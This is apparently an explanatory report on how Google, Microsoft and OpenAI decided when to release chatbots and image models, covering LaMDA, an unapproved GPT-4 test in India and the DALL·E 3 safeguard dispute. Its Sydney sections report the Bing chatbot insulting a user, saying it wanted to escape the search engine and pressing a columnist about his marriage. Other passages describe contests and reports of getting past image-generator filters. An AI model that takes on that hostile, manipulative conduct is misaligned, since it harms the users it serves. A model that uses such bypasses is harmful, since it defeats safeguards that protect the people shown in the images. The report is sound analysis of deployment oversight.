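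Both methods helped, but LaMDA remained well below the crowdworkers in safety and in how often known sources supported its claims. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the outside world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest for an educational demo, about 30% of its replies contained facts that the researchers could not trace to a known source. Human testers who tried to provoke harmful replies mostly found common problems and missed rare ones.

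Rare problems matter more at Google's scale. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users. If each had asked LaMDA one question a month, and one reply in 10,000 had been dangerous, LaMDA would have given more than 50,000 dangerous replies a month. A research team with a few thousand test conversations could easily miss such a rare fault.

So the accuracy and safety concerns were real. It is less clear that they were why Google held LaMDA back, because it later released Bard, a chatbot based partly on the same technology, while employees were still complaining about dangerous errors. Google told the *Journal* that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products, and that with so much excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

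### The search advertising explanation

The rival explanation is that Google was protecting its income. It earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and advertisements are hard to fit into a conversation. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out in December 2022 that even a chatbot that never made mistakes would have caused this problem. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Google's AI lab DeepMind, was running a competing chatbot company when he rejected the idea that Google had been cautious. He said its leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models", according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

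In its court case over Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice similarly argued that Google had been far ahead in generative AI and had held the technology back for fear of losing that monopoly (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). Its evidence included how quickly Google produced AI tools after Microsoft entered the market. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that releasing the technology earlier was "not quite yet responsible" because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. Both sides had an interest in their account because the department needed to show that Google had harmed consumers, and Google was the defendant.

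A chatbot could hurt Google's search advertising by failing, which would make people trust Google less, or by working so well that people stopped clicking on advertisements. Google could address the first risk by fixing the chatbot before releasing it, but the second was a reason to withhold even a flawless one. The timing of Google's release doesn't tell us which fear was stronger, because Google would have had reason to set either aside once people could use ChatGPT. By then, keeping LaMDA private no longer protected Google's advertising clicks, and waiting for a better chatbot risked losing users to a competitor.

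The earliest refusals are more informative about Google's motive. Letting a few outside researchers try Meena in 2020 would have cut Google's searches very little, but the researchers could have published embarrassing transcripts. The refusals therefore fit a fear of embarrassment much better than a fear that the chatbot would replace search. The advertising motive is more plausible for 2022, when LaMDA was better at answering questions. The *Journal*'s sources said years of controversy had left executives wary that public demos could harm both Google's reputation and its search-advertising business.

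The evidence that Google made decisions to protect search is clearer for the period after ChatGPT's release. A DeepMind employee said Google had neglected AI agents for coding as it raced to defend search, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). If the employee is right, the wish to protect search may have slowed Google's chatbot before 2022 and sped it up afterwards.

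Bureaucracy may have contributed too. A column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026) blamed "chronic inertia" for Google's failure to turn the transformer into a successful product. Inertia could explain slow progress, but executives also repeatedly decided to turn down specific requests.

### Tay and Galactica

Google's executives had a warning in Tay, a chatbot Microsoft launched in 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Some Google employees cited Tay when they raised concerns about Meena, and in 2020 MIT Technology Review mentioned it as a reason to welcome Google's decision to vet Meena before releasing it.

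Meta had a similar experience with Galactica, a model that could summarise scientific knowledge, which it released two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. *Galactica* (2022), the paper describing the model, reported better results than GPT-3 on tests of technical knowledge. Scientists soon showed that the model wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense and invented references, and Meta withdrew the public demo within days.

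Like Galactica, ChatGPT confidently gave wrong answers, but it became hugely popular. This may be partly because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented reference is a serious fault, while many people used ChatGPT to write jokes and poems. People also expected less of OpenAI, which had no search engine or social network that could lose their trust.

Neither Microsoft's Tay nor Google's Bard shows that a bad chatbot would do lasting damage to an incumbent's main business. Microsoft's Kevin Scott said the company learned from Tay that it had to get serious about responsible AI, not that it should never try again (Mollman, 2023, *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*). Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after Bard made a factual error in a demo, but that drop is hard to interpret because investors may have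 been reacting less to the error than to signs that Google was falling behind Microsoft.

### A worked illustration of reputational risk

Pichai and Dean's argument can be written as a rule that a company releases a product if the gain exceeds the chance of an embarrassing failure multiplied by the loss to its existing business. The figures below are invented.

| | Startup | Incumbent |
|---|---|---|
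| Gain from release | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of an embarrassing failure | 5% | 5% |
| Existing business at stake | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| Expected loss | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Decision | Release | Hold back |

The two companies have the same product and information about its faults. They decide differently only because the incumbent has more to lose. Under this rule, the incumbent would have to get the chance of failure below 2.5% before releasing, while the startup could release at anything below 50%. Reputational risk therefore gives the incumbent a strong reason to do safety work but gives the startup very little reason to do it.

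The rule leaves out harm to the public. If a failure would also do $30 billion of harm to other people, the expected harm would be $1.5 billion, more than the startup's whole gain, but the startup would still release the chatbot. The incumbent would hold back even a chatbot whose failures were humiliating but harmless. Concern for reputation protects the public only when people find out about the harm and blame the company. They would readily do both after a racist post on Twitter, but might not after bad medical advice in a private conversation.

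Suppose a competitor releases first, and the incumbent loses customers every month it waits. If holding back would cost the incumbent $1.5 billion, the value of releasing rises to $2.5 billion, which exceeds the expected loss of $2 billion. The incumbent then releases the same product with the same 5% chance of failure. Calling the product an experiment could also reduce the possible loss. If it cut that loss from $40 billion to $15 billion, the expected loss would fall to $750 million, and the incumbent would release even without a competitor.

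Under this rule, a lab would release some models that an incumbent would have kept private. An incumbent that puts such a model in its product still risks its reputation, but how much depends on its position in the market. Microsoft was a huge company but a distant second in search, so a bad chatbot in Bing threatened far less search revenue than one from Google.

### What Google changed after ChatGPT

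In 2018, Google announced a formal structure for reviewing new projects, products and deals against its AI principles, according to Packt. But two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, according to Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. LaMDA had stayed private because executives repeatedly refused to release it, and they could reverse that decision without abolishing any rule.

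In December 2022 Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the company's founders, returned for several meetings about AI strategy, according to *New York Times* reporting from January 2023 quoted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. The *Times* also saw an internal presentation that set out three changes to the review process:

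- a fast track called the "Green Lane", which pushed the employees who check technology for fairness and ethics to approve it more quickly
- ways for the teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews
- a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in a release

According to Bloomberg, Google scored products in several categories before release. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team in December that products would still have to score 100% on child safety, but that on fairness "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". Staff responsible for safety and ethics said managers had told them not to get in the way of generative AI tools or try to stop them. At least three members of the responsible-AI team, including its head of governance and programmes, lost their jobs in company-wide layoffs in January.

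Employees who tested Bard warned that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. In February one of them wrote in an internal group that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Gennai overruled it, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened Bard to the public soon afterwards.

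Gennai disputed that account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. If she is right, the leaders knew of more risks than the reviewers had listed when they made the decision, and it is clearer who was responsible. Either way, the reviewers could influence the form of the launch but not stop it.

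Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. Pichai told the *Times* that Google would "be bold and ship things" (Fortune, 2023), while promising to do so responsibly. Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. That could be true even if Google had lowered its standards, since its old standards had kept it from releasing any comparable chatbot.

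A former employee later made the more serious claim that, after Google moved Gennai's team into its compliance and trust and safety departments, risk assessments stopped covering how a model might affect users and started covering the risk it posed to the business. If so, Google's official review was very close to the rule in the illustration. But the claim comes from one anonymous person in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, and Google called the account inaccurate.

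### How durable reputation-based caution is

In December 2022 Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT or a similar product became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". He was nearly right, as Google released Bard the following March. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but Bard's own reviewers judged that it was still not ready. The bigger change was that holding back a chatbot now hurt Google's reputation, as mistakes did, so protecting that reputation had become a reason to launch.

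Google remained cautious about child safety and search. It did not lower the score required for child safety, probably because the public would not have accepted a failure there, whatever competitors did. Fairness was easier to compromise on once people were used to biased answers from other chatbots. Google also moved more slowly in search, where it had the most to lose. In October 2023 its generative search product was still opt-in, carried a disclaimer and was available in only three countries.

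Google loosened its standard even in search. In December 2022 its leaders told staff that the risk of wrong answers was a reason to wait. At a later staff meeting Liz Reid, by then the head of Search, said Google would not hold back AI features because of "occasional problems", according to Search Engine Land's *Head of Google Search*.

OpenAI changed Google's release standards without selling Google anything, which limits how much safety Microsoft could have lost by buying OpenAI's models instead of building its own. A large technology company that built its own models might well have refused to release a chatbot in 2021, as Google did, but it would have struggled to keep refusing after a lab had released a popular one.

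## GPT-4 in Bing, 2022 to 2023: a joint safety board and a distributor that did not wait for it

OpenAI shared an early version of GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, months before it released ChatGPT and while Google was still keeping LaMDA, a less capable model, private. Microsoft began building GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. The two companies had already agreed that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review such models before release. Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without waiting for the board, and OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. OpenAI was the more cautious company in this case, contrary to the common account in which a careful incumbent gives up its own caution by buying from a hasty lab.

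### How the Deployment Safety Board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper it prepared for the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which would include putting it into a product such as Bing. Microsoft dated the process to 2021, well before any law required one. It ran roughly as follows:

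1. OpenAI develops a model that crosses a threshold.
2. Teams at both companies write up how they identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. They draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building models.
3. The board reviews these documents and examines what the model can do.
4. Microsoft separately reviews its own product, to check that the safeguards it has added, such as content filters, work.

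The design had merit because a joint board is one of the few places where someone could judge a model and the product around it together. It also gave Microsoft a part in assessing dangerous capabilities years before the company added frontier risks to its own Standard.

The companies have not disclosed the board's thresholds, its members, how they voted or whether it ever refused a model. It is also unclear whether the board still operates. The partnership announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 do not mention it, but this is only weak evidence that it has closed, because the announcements dealt mainly with commercial terms.

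It is also unclear how binding a review was. Microsoft wrote that crossing a threshold would trigger a review, but not that a release required the board's approval. This description could fit a board where both companies had to agree before a release, which would have given each a veto over the other, or one that only gave advice.

### What users in India reported

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, the chatbot had turned rude after she compared it to a robot. When she mentioned reporting it, it replied that no one would listen to or believe her, and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". *Fortune* could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resembled what American users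 saw three months later.

Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely, according to Semafor. The customer service representative on the forum did not seem to know what the chatbot was, and asked whether the complaint was about Bing.

These posts show that people had reported the chatbot's hostility well before the American launch, in a place where Microsoft could have found the reports. They don't establish that GPT-4 wrote the replies, because Sydney was Microsoft's code name for a chat feature, and the company could have run several models under that name.

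### Microsoft's changing account

| When | What Microsoft said about India |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | It had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, based on "earlier models" |
| June 2024 | The tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model |
| Later (accounts of the date differ) | It had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India |

The February 2023 statement may have been literally accurate, because a feature that began on older models in 2020 could have received GPT-4 two years later without changing its name. Another version of the statement, quoted in Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*, dated the start of testing only as "more than a year ago". Neither version gave readers reason to think that an unreleased OpenAI model had been involved.

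That allegation became public in June 2024, in a *New York Times* report that the NZ Herald republished. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said some employees there believed that the Bing test in India had included GPT-4. Someone had told him that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

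Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, so his account was weak evidence by itself. But he had little obvious financial reason to invent it. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity as a result.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied the whole story. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a "predecessor to the safety board" had reviewed and approved it. The denial was effective at the time. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the allegation was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, that it rested on what some employees believed, and that Microsoft denied it.

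Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier paper, in which Microsoft told the UK government that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the companies had used them to review GPT-4. Perhaps the processes existed before the board had its present name or membership. If so, the India test may have bypassed an earlier version of the board, but the test still lacked approval.

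The *New Yorker* returned to the episode in April 2026, in an investigation of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16*, an employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, as she was leaving a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, said the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

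The Indian news outlet Madhyamam reported in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) that the investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It also reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft had since confirmed using GPT-4.

Microsoft was still denying the test in June 2024, about a year and a half after it took place. The date when it confirmed the test is uncertain. Madhyamam placed the confirmation after the *New Yorker* article came out, which would mean the denial stood for about 22 months. But Farrow and Marantz had already written of the early release as a fact, not as an allegation that Microsoft disputed, which suggests that Microsoft may have dropped its denial sooner. A short news summary could easily have confused the order of events.

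The reports also leave some doubt about what OpenAI knew. Madhyamam reported both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not learn of it at the time. OpenAI staff might have objected to the plan and then not heard that Microsoft had gone ahead, which would fit Kokotajlo's account of how the safety board found out. Or "leadership" might mean only the directors. In either case, someone at OpenAI warned Microsoft of the risk, but Microsoft ran the test anyway.

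### The February 2023 launch and Sydney

Before the main launch, OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report described in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Lokmat Times' *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* (2023) reports that OpenAI said it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange responses, and that Microsoft went ahead anyway.

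OpenAI had commercial reasons to want a slower launch, since the new Bing would compete with ChatGPT. OpenAI was also not slow to release its own products. But its warning was specific, and users confirmed it within days.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of users in February 2023. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and said it loved him. It also insisted that he was not happily married. The *Times* put the story on its front page.

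Microsoft did test Bing before this launch. It told the UK government that it had worked with OpenAI to red-team the underlying model, and that a mixed group of experts had then red-teamed Bing itself over many rounds. Other testers used it as ordinary customers would. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together.

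Extensive testing had missed, or failed to stop, something that Roose found in one evening. Jordi Ribas, who ran search and AI at Microsoft, blamed very long conversations, which he wrote could confuse the model and lead to answers in "a tone that we did not intend". Testers who ran many short conversations would rarely have seen this.

Microsoft may also have been measuring the wrong things. It told the UK government that it had developed new measures for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), harmful content and ungrounded content. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) defines a grounded response as one whose statements are supported by its input sources, such as web search results. A declaration of love to a married stranger does not obviously fail any of these tests, because it needs no jailbreak, contains no slur or dangerous instruction, and can't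 be confirmed or refuted by a web page.

Once the problem was public, Microsoft acted quickly. It limited Bing conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing began replying that it preferred not to continue the conversation. These crude fixes made the product worse for anyone who wanted a long conversation, but they required no retraining by OpenAI. They show that a distributor can make a model safer within days by changing its own product.

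Microsoft's executives defended the launch as the only way to learn things they could not learn in a lab. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told Axios that month, as quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that the problems Roose had found would be impossible to discover in a lab.

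This argument has some merit, because a company can't anticipate everything that many thousands of people will type, and a limited preview exposes fewer of them to the faults. But Microsoft had already run a public test, and users in India had described the fault. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with no complaints of this kind. According to Semafor, he later conceded that his team's analysis had overlooked some. Public testing can substitute for laboratory testing only if the company reads what the public reports, and in November 2022 Microsoft's forum staff did not know what the complaint was about.

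Microsoft also had less to lose in search than Google did, and a market leader with more at stake might have read the complaints from India more carefully.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety reviews

The safety board's approvals also caused a dispute inside OpenAI. In late 2022 Altman reportedly told the directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one of them, according to a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* account of the events that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned within days.

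If this account is right, the joint safety board did its job on that occasion. It had approved one feature but not yet two others, and a director could check this in the record. The failure was in what the directors were told. OpenAI's nonprofit board relied on the chief executive to report the joint board's decisions, and it had no reason to ask for documents unless it already distrusted him.

The directors' distrust extended well beyond this one claim. Memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left to found Anthropic, described an "accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The *New Yorker* noted that neither set contained conclusive evidence, and that each incident might have seemed minor by itself.

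Some of these people repeated their complaints under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft came to trial in Oakland, California. Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. In a video deposition, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors' criticism of Altman's honesty was one of the week's themes.

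Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofits, testified that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The lawyers had asked him to assume that the allegation was true, so his testimony is not evidence of what Altman did.

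Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the India test posed no large risk in itself but set a bad precedent. She seems right on both points. GPT-4 could insult people and invent facts, but nobody has shown that the test caused serious harm. Models still need review before release because nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has checked. A company that skips the review for a fairly harmless model learns that it can, and it may later skip the review for a model that can break into computer systems.

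The critic thezvi thinks the India test did permanent damage by putting the idea of Sydney into the data that companies use to train later models. The publicity in February seems a likelier cause, because Roose's transcript reached far more readers than an obscure forum post. Microsoft might have avoided that publicity, though, if it had fixed the chatbot when users in India complained.

OpenAI contested the wider charge that it neglected safety. Altman called his disputes with the directors "misunderstandings" and testified that he had not tried to deceive them, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he described himself as honest and trustworthy when Musk's lawyers confronted him with his former colleagues' testimony. Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people there worked on safety and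 that in his experience the company had not put profit first. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his experience as a director does not cover the GPT-4 reviews.

On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal. Because the case was decided on timing, the court made no finding on whether Altman had misled the directors about safety approvals or whether Microsoft had ignored the safety board.

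### Whether one product group bypassed a sound procedure

On a more charitable reading of the India test, the procedure was sound and one Microsoft team failed to follow it. Large companies constantly run small experiments on their products, and an engineer swapping one model for another in a test that had been running since 2020 might not have thought of it as a release. Microsoft's description of the board's remit mentions a first release or deployment but not limited tests.

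Shaw's denial gives this reading some support. If Microsoft's spokesman did not know in 2024 which model had run in India, perhaps few people outside the Bing team had known in 2022. He also said that Microsoft went through a review and got approval before the February launch, as one would expect if the company generally took the process seriously and India was a lapse.

This reading does not fit well with what happened afterwards. Both companies had people who could act once they knew about the test, but according to Kokotajlo, the safety board did nothing. Hilton, who was also at OpenAI then, remembered the same lack of response. A sound procedure would at least have led to an investigation, and OpenAI's directors would have heard the findings from Altman, not from an employee who happened to catch one of them as she was leaving.

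In its October 2023 paper, Microsoft told the UK government that the board's process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4". If Shaw is right, that was true of the February launch. But people in India had used the model before the review, and a government reading the paper would naturally have assumed that the review came first.

A lone product group is an even weaker explanation for the February launch. Putting a chatbot into Bing was one of Microsoft's most prominent launches in years, and the company's president and chief technology officer both defended it in public. If OpenAI did warn Microsoft to go slowly, the people who overrode the warning had the authority to do so and may also have had the board's approval. If they did, the procedure worked as designed, and Microsoft still released a chatbot with a fault that users had already reported.

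It is also hard to call a procedure sound if one team can bypass it without anyone noticing. Nothing appears to have physically prevented Microsoft from serving GPT-4 to users before the board reviewed it. OpenAI had trained the model on Microsoft's cloud and shared it with the company months earlier, so the board depended on Microsoft's staff to submit the model and wait. A technical lock that blocked outside users' access to a new model until an approval was recorded would have forced the Bing team to ask for one.

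OpenAI was in a poor position to enforce the rule because Microsoft was its main investor and supplied its computing power. In early 2023, within months of the India test, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. There is no direct evidence that this money kept OpenAI quiet, but complaining loudly about a small test would have meant criticizing the company it depended on for its next model.

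Altman described a much stronger position for OpenAI when Microsoft's lawyer questioned him at the trial. He testified that Microsoft can commercialise OpenAI's research only to the extent that OpenAI does so itself or with other partners, so if OpenAI held something back for safety reasons, "Microsoft doesn't get that either." But some Bing users had GPT-4 before OpenAI released it under its own name in March 2023. Users in India had it in late 2022, and the new Bing's first users had it in February. OpenAI may well have consented to the February launch, since it was a partner in the project. But its right to withhold a model was most useful before it gave Microsoft GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. After that, OpenAI could stop Microsoft only by enforcing the right against its largest investor.

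## DALL·E 3 in Microsoft Designer, 2023 to 2024: a fault reported by the distributor's employee

OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft in the case of GPT-4 in Bing, but in December 2023 a Microsoft engineer, Shane Jones, warned OpenAI about DALL·E 3, its model for generating images from text. Jones believed he had found a way past the model's safeguards. Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to the public in several overlapping products, including Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and Copilot Designer. OpenAI had trained the model but Microsoft ran these products, so it was not obvious which company should fix a fault.

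### Jones's reports, December 2023 to March 2024

Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for about six years. He did not help build the image generator and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The first two dates below come from his statements to GeekWire in *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*, and the rest come from the letters in his *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024).

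| Date | What Jones did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | Told his managers, then filed a report with Microsoft's internal security desk | The desk closed the case that day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| December 9 | Filed a report through OpenAI's website | He received no reply |
| December 14 | Posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3 | Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it, and he did |
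| January 30, 2024 | Wrote to two US senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | Both companies denied that his technique worked |
| February 14 | Asked colleagues, in an internal post, to take Copilot Designer off the market | The post got more than 70,000 views, and the product stayed up |
| March 6 | Wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a committee of Microsoft's board | Microsoft had blocked several prompts by March 8 |

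CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive images* also reported the March letter to the FTC. The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to comment further (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

The security desk told Jones that it watched Microsoft's network and user accounts for cyberattacks, and that his report didn't seem to affect either. The desk was probably right about that, since nobody had broken into anything. But Microsoft was serving the model to its own customers, and the desk gave no sign in its reply that it would tell the team responsible for Designer.

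Jones told his managers about the LinkedIn letter soon after posting it. His manager then told him that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and that an explanation would follow by email. According to Jones, the explanation never came, and the department refused to deal with him directly. Jones could not find out whether Microsoft, which had an observer on OpenAI's board, had delivered his letter to the directors. In March he asked a committee of Microsoft's board to investigate whether the company's lawyers had interfered with the OpenAI board's duty to pursue its mission.

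Microsoft had an arguable reason for wanting the letter taken down. Companies commonly ask people who find a flaw to allow time for a fix before going public, and Jones had waited only five days after writing to OpenAI. But his letter didn't explain how to get past the filters, so deleting it did little for users, though it spared both companies some bad publicity.

### The companies' denials

After the January letters, Microsoft said it had investigated and found that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received his report and reached the same conclusion about its own systems. Microsoft added that a senior product leader had passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI. Jones told GeekWire that Microsoft had still not contacted him to discuss the problem.

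It is hard to say who was right, because the companies were checking their own products and Jones did not publish his technique. Both sides may have been describing the same result, since Jones claimed to get past "some" of the filters, while the companies may have counted a bypass only if a forbidden picture got past all of them. The companies could also have tested the technique after someone had fixed the flaw, though Jones wrote on December 14 that it still worked.

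The denials matter less for Jones's later complaints, which did not depend on any bypass. By February he was reporting that Copilot Designer added sexualised women to pictures when the user had asked for something non-sexual, such as a car accident. He told the FTC that other pictures showed political bias, underage drinking and misuse of trademarks. He sent Microsoft's board committee a link to more than 200 examples.

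Jones argued that both companies had known about the sexualised pictures before launch, and quoted OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document published with the model. OpenAI disclosed in it that innocent prompts could produce suggestive images, especially of women, but the passage Jones quoted described an early version. OpenAI reported that in the launch version the rate of such images had fallen to 0.7% on prompts it had designed to provoke them.

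That test is weak evidence about Microsoft's products, because OpenAI's red-teamers used ChatGPT and the API, and OpenAI warned that the two had different safeguards and could give different results. Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the faults he had found in Copilot Designer. If he was right, Microsoft was selling the same model with weaker safeguards.

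### The Taylor Swift deepfakes

In late January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter). 404 Media traced them to the forum 4chan and to a Telegram channel where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities (*Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*). The research firm Graphika linked them to daily contests on 4chan to defeat the filters of popular image generators, including Designer and OpenAI's DALL-E, according to OODA Loop's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge*.

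This evidence ties the images to people who used Designer, but it does not prove that they made the images with Designer, because they were trying several tools. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its product made the images, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. MSPowerUser's *People who created deep fakes of Taylor Swift thought it was a game* reports that OpenAI also said its tools had not made them. If "tools" meant ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, that statement did not rule out that OpenAI's model had made the images inside Microsoft's product.

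Jones called the deepfakes an example of the kind of abuse he had feared. He did not attribute them to the flaw he had found, so they don't prove his first report right either.

Microsoft had strengthened Designer's filtering of text prompts anyway by January 29, according to SiliconANGLE (2024), days after 404 Media first reported on the Telegram group. Microsoft said it was acting "out of extreme caution" while it investigated. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the deepfakes "alarming and terrible" in a television interview and said "we have to act". Two weeks later, Jones quoted "we have to act" in his internal post to argue for withdrawing the product.

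### Who could repair each layer

A user's request passed through several safeguards before it became a picture, and the two companies controlled different ones. The age rating and the reporting channel did not change the pictures, but they affected who saw them and how quickly anyone fixed a fault.

| Layer | Who could repair it | What that company did |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | OpenAI | Filtered the training pictures before launch; mentioned no retraining in its reply to Jones |
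| OpenAI's filters | OpenAI | Added refusals, blocklists and image checks before launch; denied that Jones had bypassed them |
| Microsoft's filters | Microsoft | Tightened them in November 2023, January 2024 and March 2024 |
| Age rating of the Android app | Microsoft | Still had it at "E for Everyone" on March 6, 2024, despite Jones's request |
| Reporting channel | Each company, for its own | Microsoft defended its channels as "robust" |

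Jones wanted OpenAI to find and remove harmful pictures from the training data and probably retrain the model. "There were not very many limits on what that model was capable of," he told CNBC, as quoted in IT Brew's *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech* (2024). OpenAI had removed the most explicit material, but it had also deliberately loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow filters for the worst categories. The broad filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. Loosening them reduced that bias and gave OpenAI more training data. The stricter filtering Jones wanted could have brought the bias back, so OpenAI had to weigh one harm against another as well as decide how much effort to spend.

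Some of OpenAI's filters were in ChatGPT, which could refuse a request or rewrite it before DALL·E 3 received it. Others checked the finished picture. OpenAI tested these filters with 500 prompts that were likely to produce pictures of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image generator's own checks stopped another 29%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. More than half of the refusals therefore came from ChatGPT. A distributor that used DALL·E 3 in a different product would need to replace ChatGPT's filtering, or the remaining filters would have more to catch.

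Checks on finished pictures also miss some of the content they are meant to catch. OpenAI tested its detector for sexual content on 64 difficult pictures, many with only a small offensive area. An early version caught one, and the best version caught about 50. OpenAI got part of that improvement by using a Microsoft image-recognition service to correct the training labels, and it thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams for their help with safe deployment. The companies could evidently cooperate on safeguards before the launch.

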